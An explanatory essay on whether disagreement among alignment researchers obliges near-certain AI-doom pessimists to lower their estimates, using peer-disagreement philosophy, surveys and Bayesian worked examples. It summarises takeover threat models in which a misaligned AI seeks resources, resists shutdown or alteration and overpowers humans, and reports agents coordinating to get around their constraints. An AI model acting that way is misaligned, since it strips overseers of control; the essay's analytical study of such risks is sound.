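# Whether disagreement among alignment researchers obliges pessimists to lower near-certain doom estimates

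## The question and the ideas it needs

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its hardest problem concerns superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task. Many alignment researchers think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world, but they disagree widely about how likely that is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives several insiders' public estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A small group of researchers gives figures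 above 95%.

Suppose a researcher in that small group is 98% sure of catastrophe, and she learns that colleagues of similar skill put the chance at 25% or lower. They have read the same arguments she has, and nobody has private data. Before they compared numbers, she would have said they were about as likely as she was to get a question like this right. Does their disagreement itself give her a reason to lower her estimate, and if so, by how much?

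The answer has some bearing on policy. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who is nearly certain of doom, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause in development is not enough and that only a permanent ban on general superintelligence will do. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 15% may prefer to put the effort into safety research and outside audits. But estimates only loosely predict policy views. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a book review by a writer who shares about half of the near-certain view, ends by calling it outrageous that anyone is trying to build superintelligence.

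### The near-certain case and the benign models

A near-certain doom estimate is a probability of about 95% or more that advanced AI, built with something like present methods, will lead to human extinction or permanent loss of control. Here, "pessimist" means only someone who holds such an estimate, so Hubinger, at over 10%, does not count as one. The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their thesis is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares has given the probability of extinction on current trends as "at least 95%", according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had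 a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Yampolskiy's figure is 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Their case starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can enlarge or redesign a digital mind in ways that nobody can redesign a brain. An AI that can carry out long and difficult projects has to keep pursuing an aim through every obstacle, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps pursuing a win, and it needs no feelings to do so. Developers cannot reliably choose that aim, because a training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the behavior looks right, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is aiming for. Natural selection favored humans who survived and reproduced, but it also left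 them craving ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training for helpfulness to produce unintended aims in the same way. Whatever its aim, an AI will usually do better if it has more resources and people cannot switch it off or alter it. The pessimists therefore expect it to come into conflict with humans, even without hating them, and to win. They also think developers get only one critical try, because a method that worked on weak systems gets its first real test on a system able to kill everyone. Yampolskiy argues that lasting control is impossible because it would have to survive every hack and every round of self-improvement forever, and he compares the "perpetual safety machine" this would require to a perpetual motion machine.

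Colleagues with lower estimates often accept much of this. The Argument's reviewer agrees that humans could not contain a superintelligence with long-term goals of its own. Their estimates are lower because they hold some benign model, an account of how AI development will go in which catastrophe is avoidable or unlikely. In one such model, alignment happens by default because ordinary training already produces systems that try to do what people want. The essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* bases this view on how nice and "somewhat naive" current AI models seem. Others expect people to achieve alignment through hard work. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that simple fixes made the company's models behave markedly better between May and November 2025 on tests in which one AI tries to provoke another into misconduct. Leike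 calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, but thinks people need only build a trustworthy AI that matches them at alignment research, which could then take on the harder job. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thinks international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Those who hold another benign model expect warning shots, in which a weaker AI tries and fails to take over the world, or causes a disaster bad enough that governments halt development, before any AI is able to succeed.

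One person can hold several of these models at once, and each then backs up the others. This is why the number of open steps in the argument matters. Kraus finds three questions that the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. A reader who gives the pessimist's answer to each question a 90% chance, taking the earlier answers as given, arrives at about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Reaching 98% would require an average of about 99.3% per question. A colleague can therefore agree with a pessimist on nearly everything, have slightly more doubt at each step, and still report a very different number.

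### Credence, peers and two kinds of evidence

Philosophers have studied this kind of problem closely since the early 2000s, mostly with examples far simpler than AI. They use the term "credence" for a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 98% sure of a claim has a credence of 0.98 in it. Two people disagree, in this sense, whenever their credences differ, so a researcher who puts the probability of doom at 60% disagrees with one who puts it at 98%, even though both think doom is more likely than not.

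An epistemic peer is someone you judged, before learning of the disagreement, to be as likely as you to be right on the question. That judgment takes into account ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias. Peers need not match on each of these, since one person's greater knowledge can make up for another's greater care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes a "likelihood peer", who is as likely as you to be right on the question, from a "conditional peer", who is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. If I am very confident that global warming is happening, and I think Taylor is as likely as I am to judge the matter correctly, I expect Taylor to agree with me. I may also think that if Taylor disagreed, there would be a 95% chance that I was right and Taylor wrong. Taylor is then my likelihood peer but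 not my conditional peer. In another example, two students, Janice and Danny, have often given different homework answers. In those cases each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. Danny has to regard Janice as a conditional peer, because they have been right equally often when they disagreed. A pessimist can respect her colleagues' general competence and still expect to be the one who is right when they disagree about doom. Much of the dispute is about whether she is entitled to expect that.

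First-order evidence bears directly on the question. For AI risk, it includes arguments about how training shapes goals, as well as incidents such as the one Yampolskiy described in September 2026, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents worked together for four months to get around their constraints. Higher-order evidence concerns how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. For example, a person's lack of sleep is higher-order evidence against their reasoning, and a capable colleague's dissent arguably is too.

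The standard example comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and decide to split the bill evenly. One does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each owes $43. Another does the same and becomes highly confident of $45. The two have eaten out together for years, and when their answers have differed, each has been right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that the first diner should lower his confidence in $43 and raise his confidence in $45 until the two are roughly equal. He can't reply that his friend must have slipped this time because the answer is $43, since the disagreement has put his own sum in doubt.

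Christensen also has a case that involves judgment, which makes it closer to forecasting AI than dividing a bill is. Two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and models, which they apply partly by deciding which past situations resemble the present one. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks that here, too, each should move toward the other's estimate. Alignment researchers differ from the meteorologists in that they can't compare long records of past forecasts, since nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence.

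Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement requires moving one's credence toward the peer's. Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, explains the motive for the view: a peer's dissent is evidence that one has misread the first-order evidence, and this should reduce one's confidence. The strongest common form is the equal weight view, which gives a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, illustrates it with a couple who disagree about whether they spent last year's holiday in Italy. One has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.4, so both should move to 0.6. Conciliationists do not recommend the plain average in every case, but the example shows how large a revision they can require.

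The steadfast view holds that one may sometimes keep one's credence unchanged when a peer disagrees. A variant of the restaurant case makes this view attractive. The diner now works out the sum on paper, repeats it by another method, and checks it several ways on a reliable calculator, getting $43 each time. His friend, who was also writing and pressing buttons, says she has consistently got $45. Many people feel that he hardly needs to lower his confidence in his answer. Steadfast philosophers think that serious disputes in fields like philosophy resemble this case more than the quick sum. The comparison looks strained for AI risk, since both sides have checked their reasoning for years but neither has a check nearly as reliable as a calculator.

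### The argument in five premises

Applied to the researcher at 98%, the case for coming down is this:

1. The dissenters are answering the same question as she is.
2. They are her epistemic peers, or near enough.
3. A peer's dissent is evidence that she has made an error.
4. She has nothing independent that cancels this evidence.
5. A near-certain credence cannot absorb the evidence and stay where it was.

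If all five hold, she should lower her estimate. By the same reasoning, her colleague at 25% should raise theirs, so the argument doesn't support complacency.

Premise 1 fails if the numbers measure different things. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The estimates also assume different conditions. MIRI's research leadership puts extinction "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive policy response soon, whereas Greenblatt's 7% assumes that they do a great deal. Someone could give catastrophe a 98% chance if developers build superintelligence with present methods, think there is a one in four chance that they will, and see no danger otherwise. That person's overall estimate would be about 25%, and the two numbers would not conflict. Some pessimists may not be reporting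 a measured probability. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that his 99% "just represents the impossibility" of building a controlled superintelligence. Similarly, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, insists that their thesis is about what will happen, not how confident anyone should be. That defends the book against one complaint, but a reader who accepts the thesis still has some credence in it, and the argument from disagreement applies to that credence.

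Pessimists who deny premise 2 say that the dissenters have missed a key argument, have a worse record, or have a motive to ignore the danger. Yampolskiy says that he has met no real counterargument so far, and adds that "some people get paid really well to keep working on it". The charge about pay has an advantage over the charge of a missed argument because it does not presuppose that the pessimist is right about AI. Many conciliationists require this under a principle called Independence, which bars a pessimist from using the disputed reasoning to discount a dissenter.

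Some defenders of the steadfast view reject premise 3. They say that one body of evidence can permit more than one reasonable conclusion, so two colleagues can disagree without either having made a mistake. Christensen tests this with two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same literature. One gives 65% to the first of two diagnoses and 35% to the second, and the other gives the reverse. The treatment for the first diagnosis is excruciating. The doctor who favors that diagnosis can hardly say that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion equally well and then order the treatment anyway. Either the colleague has weighed the evidence less well, or the doctor should move toward the colleague's estimate. A pessimist who wants governments to shut down an industry because of her estimate is in much the same position.

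A researcher can accept that dissent usually counts and still reject premise 4 if she has a specific reason to discount this dissent. In the restaurant case, the reason might be that the friend had drunk a bottle of wine. Among researchers, the most likely reason is that people copied their views from one another. Christensen observes that if 117 people independently reach the opposite conclusion, the four who disagree with them should worry, but far less if 116 of the 117 took the word of the last one. Alignment is a small field in which people share employers and friends, and the pessimists are at least as close-knit as their critics.

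A pessimist can reply to premise 5 that she has known about the dissent for years and that 98% is her estimate after allowing for it. She can also reply that her first-order evidence is too strong for a few colleagues' disagreement to change her estimate much, just as a physicist need not revise her views because a neighbor has plans for a perpetual motion machine. Either reply could be right in principle, but a credence of 98% leaves only two percentage points for every way catastrophe might not happen. Those two points have to cover both the benign models her colleagues believe in and the chance that she has misjudged them.

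## What alignment researchers estimate, and whether they answer the same question

The most recent survey of people close to this debate dates from February 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 meeting, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more. A researcher who estimates 98% is therefore above all 59, and more than 70 points above half of them.

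These 59 people are not a random sample of alignment researchers. People who think AI is harmless rarely attend a summit about extinction, which probably raises the estimates, but the choice of guests may lower them. One commenter complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, then asked them to read memos by its leading members before polling them. The commenter thought this cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organizer answered that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Another commenter named five schools of thought outside the cluster, including MIRI, the campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning, and an attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The 15% is therefore a poor guide to how common high estimates are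 in the field. But the argument from disagreement needs only a good number of capable people who know the arguments and give much lower figures, and the survey includes them. It doesn't give their reasons, which are the subject of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

Survey results can depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical AI safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. One person answered 98% and 96%, and another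 answered about 2% to both. On the second question, the handful of respondents from MIRI had an average of 80% and a median of 70%, while those who named another employer averaged 28%.

At about the same time, other researchers surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organizations. They asked about existential catastrophe due to AI in general, including deliberate misuse, so the answers should have been higher than Bensinger's, but the median was 10%. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The survey also offered fourteen answer options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low numbers look normal. Bensinger's respondents were unsure what they were estimating. One answered 50% to the second question but added that a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 15%.

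### What the named estimates measure

Researchers who give figures under their own names also choose which event to estimate and by what date. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the board of its nonprofit parent in September 2026, published two estimates in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, gave his estimate in an online discussion of the Summit survey. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, and the blogger Scott Alexander are not alignment researchers. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander breaks his estimate into more parts than most researchers do.

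| Person | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 4% and 15% | Risk from AI, chiefly irreversible loss of control | Next year and next three years |
| William MacAskill | 1% to 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | No date |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next ten years |
| Scott Alexander | 20% | The first AIs that people could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | Current level of safety effort |
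| Buck Shlegeris | About 35% | AI takeover | Next ten years |
| Nate Soares | At least 95% | Human extinction | Current trends continue |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" | No date |

Hardly any two rows describe the same event over the same period. Christiano's 15% is far below Soares's 95%, but it covers only three years. In the same statement, Christiano writes that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Suppose "expect" means 80%, and that all the risk comes by this route. Then 15% implies about a 19% chance that someone builds such a system within three years (0.15 ÷ 0.8). A pessimist who agreed about the timing but put the chance of losing control at 98% would report 18%, only three percentage points higher, despite disagreeing considerably about how dangerous such a system would be.

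Christiano says the figures express subjective beliefs and don't come from a model that gives stable estimates. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. That makes small differences between estimates meaningless and casts doubt on the precision of Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

### If someone builds it, and whether anyone will

False disagreement arises mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is conditional on someone building superintelligence, while the Summit question covers catastrophe from any cause, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

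Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if developers build superintelligence with present methods. One is sure that developers will do so this century, and reports 95%. The other thinks this is 60% likely, which gives a 57% chance of catastrophe from superintelligence (0.95 × 0.6). She also sees a 10% chance of some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, in the remaining 40% of cases, which adds four points. Her total is 61%, 34 points below the first researcher's, although they agree about how dangerous it is to build superintelligence with present methods.

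Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of trading overall probabilities of doom, which people in the field call "p(doom)". *Yudkowsky on Don't use p(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records his suggestion that people instead ask one another for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The post itself recommends, more modestly, at least separating the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the chance all things considered, because how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently people will handle it are different questions.

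The two parts can't always be multiplied as simply as in the example. Alexander settled on 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He now sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in time, and multiplying should bring his estimate down to 12%. He has left it at about 20%. A pause is more likely in worlds where progress is slow and there are many warnings, and in those worlds alignment was already more likely to succeed. A pause also mostly postpones the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower an estimate that has no end date. The woman at 61% can count a delay past 2100 as safety only because the Summit question ends there. Alexander admits that he may simply be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

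The Summit attendees probably disagree with the pessimists about how dangerous superintelligence would be, not just about whether anyone will build it. The organizers also asked for the year by which AGI would be 50% likely, defining AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045, so every respondent thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2045. If they also believed that AGI leads to superintelligence built with present methods, and that this is 95% likely to end in catastrophe, none of them could consistently have put the chance of catastrophe below about 47%. But at least half put it at 25% or less.

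Those respondents must disagree with the pessimists on at least one point. Some may doubt that superintelligence will follow AGI this century, or expect governments to stop it. Others may expect developers to be using better methods by then. The rest must reject the 95% figure. The survey can't show how many hold each view, but few of them can have reached 25% only by expecting AI to stall.

### Extinction, takeover and other losses

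Estimates can also be far apart because people use "doom" for different outcomes. Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at 35% and says he mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people then living would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that literal extinction would be about 25% likely. Together, these figures give roughly a 9% chance of extinction (0.35 × 0.25), close to Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for extinction within ten years. Shlegeris's and Hubinger's published figures look more than three times apart, but most of that gap comes from the choice of event. The comparison is inexact because Greenblatt allows three centuries after the takeover for extinction to happen.

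Greenblatt and Soares have argued over this directly. Greenblatt thinks some humans would remain alive, in the ordinary sense, in most of the worlds where AI takes over, because keeping them alive would take very little of a victorious AI's resources. Soares finds survival less likely and also counts more outcomes as death, including a future in which the AI replaces people with creatures that differ from us as dogs differ from wolves, or one in which digital copies of humanity are sold to aliens. He says a book title has no room for such exceptions. Greenblatt replies that a takeover with survivors would still be a bad outcome, because most of what the future could have held would be lost. Their disagreement matters a great deal to the claim that everyone dies, but much less to a near-certain doom estimate that also counts permanent loss of control.

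What counts as loss of control is also unclear. One Summit respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on events. Alexander's 20% covers AIs that want to eliminate humanity. If that doesn't happen, he sees a 30% chance that something else, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or an engineered plague, permanently curtails human potential. That adds 24 points (30% of the remaining 80%), so he could fairly report either 20% or 44%.

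People can cause some of these outcomes with AI that does exactly what they tell it. Of the Summit respondents, 73% wanted more effort on the danger of humans using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they slightly favored less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Some of the 25% may therefore come from dangers that the pessimists' argument doesn't address. If so, the respondents' estimates for misaligned AI alone are further below the pessimists' than the survey suggests.

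### The disagreement that remains

Some moderates reject the conditional claim outright, so premise 1 holds for them. Shlegeris says that he and MacAskill both dispute the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be claiming a probability above 98% on the current trajectory. He thinks a figure above 20% is easy to defend but one above 98% is unreasonable for something "this wildly unknown and complex". Like the pessimists, both men are judging what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so their disagreement doesn't come from doubting that anyone will.

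Greenblatt has pressed the book's defenders on a further ambiguity in the phrase "present methods." Read narrowly, the thesis is that everyone would die if developers scaled today's techniques directly to superintelligence while understanding them no better than they do now. Read broadly, it is that everyone dies if developers build superintelligence on the current trajectory, unless there is a miracle or a pause of many years. Greenblatt finds the broad claim much harder to support. He expects companies to have enormous amounts of labor from AIs well short of superintelligence before they can build it, and he thinks this labor will probably have changed the methods by then. Like Leike, he thinks trustworthy early systems could then align their successors.

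One defender of the book found this reply baffling, arguing that if current techniques look lethal and future ones might be worse, the fact that they will be different is not reassuring. But future techniques might also be better, and a pessimist who makes the broad claim has to say how likely that is. Another critic asked Greenblatt whether AIs could do enough alignment work without a substantial slowdown. He answered that he had not analyzed the question properly and that, having thought through some examples, he expected to raise his estimate of the risk, though he still disagreed that success was very unlikely. Part of the gap therefore depends on a forecast about research, and Greenblatt, one of the better-informed moderates, admits he is unsure about it.

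MacAskill disagrees more fundamentally. He pictures people aligning or controlling an AI slightly below human level, then working with that AI to handle the next one, and so on in small steps, which he expects to come at a manageable pace. His best guess is that once AI has fully automated AI research, a year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, although he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger jump. Christiano thinks that within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. MacAskill suspects that differences over speed explain much of why he is more optimistic than some other moderates. They explain less of his disagreement with MIRI. Bensinger, replying to MacAskill's review of the book, argued that slower progress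 would still end in disaster, comparing it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

That exchange also shows how easily people in this field misjudge what they disagree about. Bensinger first took MacAskill to be more or less telling governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down and called the current situation crazy. After Shlegeris explained MacAskill's position, Bensinger concluded it sounded as if the two sides mostly agreed on what MIRI cared about most, including close monitoring of computing power and the possible need for a halt. Their disagreement about policy had shrunk a good deal, but the gap in their probability estimates had not, with MacAskill still putting the risk between 1% and 10%.

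MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that alignment work will be insufficient, even with help from near-human AI and whatever extra time people can gain. A commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident that it will be enough. That is a fair challenge to someone whose estimate is 5%, but a much weaker one to Shlegeris, who at 35% is not confident of either outcome.

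## How much dissent should move a near-certain estimate

In the earlier example, the pessimist's estimate is 98% and her peer's is 25%. If both are estimates of the chance of doom if developers build superintelligence with present methods, then premises 1 and 2 of the argument hold, and she needs to know how much her peer's 25% should count against her 98%.

### Why a peer's opinion should weigh as much as one's own

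The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the equal weight view into three claims. Defeat is in effect premise 3, that a peer's dissent is evidence of error. Equal Weight is the claim that this evidence is exactly as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right. Independence is the claim that you may not use the disputed reasoning to discount the peer. A pessimist can accept Defeat but reject Equal Weight, in which case she might lower her estimate from 98% to 95% and think that was enough.

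The view that disagreement can undermine a confident estimate fits how people ordinarily treat testimony. If a newcomer with no view about AI learns that a capable researcher puts the risk at 25%, the newcomer has some reason to think the risk is around 25%. It would be strange if the same information became worthless to anyone who had already made up their mind. A pessimist might reply that she always knew a capable person could disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen answers that possible disagreement only reminds people that they are fallible, whereas actual disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake.

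The usual argument for Equal Weight compares people to thermometers. If you and I have equally reliable thermometers, and in the same room yours reads 75 degrees and mine reads 72, it would be irrational for me to keep believing it is 72 just because that is the reading on mine, or to decide that yours must be broken because it doesn't match. A researcher likewise takes in evidence and arrives at a credence, and an outsider who thought two researchers equally reliable would have no reason to favor either. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) examines whether people should see themselves this way. Anyone who does, it seems, can't reasonably trust their own convictions over someone else's without a prior reason to.

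In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines you watching a horse race with a friend whom you consider as good a judge as you are. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is equally confident that Horse B did. Suppose it were reasonable for you to be 70% sure that you were right. You would then have some evidence that you are the better judge, since you would probably have got this race right and she would have got it wrong. After many such races, without either of you learning the results, you would be extremely confident that you were the better judge, solely because she kept disagreeing with you. Elga calls this absurd, even if you really are the better judge. Alignment researchers have argued about doom for years without a result to check. A pessimist who attributes each new disagreement to a colleague's error, and thinks less of the colleague as a result, is reasoning in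 the same way.

To favor her own view, a pessimist needs a positive reason to think she is the better judge. She may object that no two researchers are exact peers, which is probably true but doesn't help her much. Two people rarely weigh exactly the same either, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you will plan as if they did.

If the two researchers split the difference between 98% and 25%, they arrive at about 62%. Averaging in log-odds, a scale on which the step from 98% to 99% is much larger than the step from 50% to 51%, gives about 80%. The pessimist is no longer near-certain under either method. The diners who calculated their shares as $43 and $45 can each become less confident in their own answer without believing that the share is $44. Similarly, the pessimist can become less confident that the disaster will happen without expecting it to kill fewer people.

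The equal weight view also covers people who are not quite equals. Elga says your confidence that you are right should match the confidence you would have had, before thinking the issue through, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have expected her to be the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements. When you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. A pessimist with an advantage of that size could give her own estimate four times the weight of her colleague's, but she would still come down to about 83%.

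### What each dissenter does to the odds

Unlike a simple average, a Bayesian calculation accounts for how reliable people are at this kind of question. It treats a colleague's opinion as evidence, whose strength depends on how much more likely that opinion would be if the claim were false than if it were true. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) consider this the correct method for anyone who has the probabilities it needs. They also consider it unrealistic, because a person would need a view in advance about what every peer she might meet would think if the claim were true and if it were false.

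With simple assumptions the calculation is short. Suppose a researcher who studies the question reaches a benign view with probability 0.7 if the benign view is true, and with probability 0.3 if it is false. A credence of 98% is the same as odds of 49 to 1 in favor of doom. When the pessimist meets one dissenter, Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply those odds by the chance of a benign opinion if doom is coming, divided by its chance if doom isn't coming:

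new odds of doom = 49 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 21

Odds of 21 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 95.5%. Each further dissenter multiplies the odds by 3/7, as long as the dissenters formed their opinions independently. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often alignment researchers are right about questions like this one. The table therefore also shows the results if researchers are right less or more than 70% of the time.

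| Independent dissenters | Researchers right 60% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| One | 97% | 95.5% | 84% |
| Two | 96% | 90% | 38% |
| Three | 94% | 79% | 6% |
| Five | 87% | 41% | Under 0.1% |

In the middle column, the first dissenter lowers the pessimist's estimate by 2.5 percentage points and the fifth lowers it by 21. Each cuts the odds by the same proportion, but a percentage near 98% moves little at first. A pessimist who adjusts slightly after each argument, then forgets the adjustment before the next, could argue with every dissenter in the field and stay above 95%.

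The more reliable a pessimist thinks her colleagues' judgments are, the more their dissent should lower her estimate of doom. If she thinks they do only slightly better than a coin toss, five dissenters should barely change it. If she thinks they are right nine times in ten, two should bring it below 50%. So she can't consistently call alignment researchers excellent judges of the subject and also dismiss their conclusions.

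The middle column also favors her by starting her estimate at 98%. If her own judgment is right only 70% of the time, like everyone else's, it can raise her estimate from 50% to at most 70%. To reach 98% with one such judgment, she must have been at about 95% before she began thinking the question through. She may instead believe her judgment is right 98% of the time. But if her colleagues are her peers, theirs is too, and the first dissenter brings her down to 50%.

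She could dispute the 0.3 instead. Perhaps her colleagues would reach benign views almost as often if doom were coming, because they want to believe them or because their jobs depend on holding them. If each colleague has a 0.7 chance of holding the benign view when it is true and a 0.6 chance when it is false, her estimate is still about 96% after five dissenters. She would need evidence for the 0.6, though, and under Independence that evidence can't come from her own case for doom.

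Real colleagues are also less definite than the calculation assumes. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% is undecided rather than convinced that the outcome will be benign. If the arguments for doom are as strong as the pessimist thinks, she should expect them to convince most capable people who study them, so each person who remains undecided is weak evidence that the arguments are less strong than she thinks.

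The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if peers' disagreement should lower your confidence, their agreement should raise it, provided they are more confident than you were. In the calculation, each independent supporter multiplies the odds of doom by 7/3, which cancels one dissenter, so only the difference between the number of dissenters and supporters matters. Three dissenters and two supporters leave her at 95.5%, the same as one dissenter alone, while a hundred dissenters and ninety-five supporters leave her at 41%.

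Elga accepts that a large majority should outweigh anyone's own opinion. If you do a sum and 99 people you consider your equals at arithmetic all get the same different answer, you should become extremely confident in theirs. Your own careful thinking then counts for only a hundredth of the total, and Elga says we should learn to live with how odd that seems. The same reasoning gives an incredible result when applied to alignment researchers. If the pessimist counts the nine Summit respondents who answered 70% or more as supporters and the other fifty as dissenters, her credence in doom falls below one in a trillion, even though the lowest estimate among the fifty was 5%. The calculation goes wrong because it treats 59 people who work on the same problem, and often know one another, as if each had studied it alone.

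### When ten dissenters count as two

Alignment researchers share employers, friends, teachers and reading, and they often adopt the opinion of someone they trust, so their mistakes tend to be correlated. Elga grants in a note that the equal weight view has to take account of how independently people reached their conclusions. Clemen and Winkler (1985) quantified the effect of dependence on combined expert forecasts. Their paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones.

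A rough formula for that smaller number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of n equally good estimates has the same expected error as the average of that smaller number of independent ones. The formula gives n if ρ is 0, and 1 if ρ is 1, because everyone then makes the same mistake. Since it comes from averaging estimates, it is only an approximation for people who hold either a doom view or a benign view, but it shows how quickly correlation reduces the number of independent opinions a group is equivalent to. The next table applies it to ten dissenters who are each right 70% of the time.

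| Correlation between dissenters | Ten dissenters count as | Pessimist's credence falls from 98% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 95% |

At a correlation of 0.5, any number of dissenters counts as at most two independent ones, so even a thousand would leave her at 90%. Clemen and Winkler say the value of each further source can drop very rapidly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds little.

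Correlation between the dissenters' opinions helps the pessimist a great deal, but not enough to keep her near-certain. With ten dissenters, she stays at 95% or above only if the correlation is at least about 0.88, which would make their opinions nearly duplicates. Nobody knows the true correlation among alignment researchers, but people who formed their views at rival companies, universities and independent nonprofits have surely not all repeated one person's opinion.

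Colleagues can make the same mistake without copying one another, because they are all looking at the same evidence. Many benign views rest partly on how well-behaved current AI models seem. If a superintelligence would behave quite differently, everyone who reasons from current models is wrong for the same reason, and twenty such opinions are little better as evidence than one. Pessimists who reason from how natural selection shaped human desires share a weak point in the same way. Reliance on shared evidence also makes the 1% in the first row hard to take seriously. Careful readers can tell the pessimist what the available evidence supports, but they can't make that evidence less misleading. If it supports a credence of 25%, the agreement of any number of careful readers should lower her estimate to about 25% and no further.

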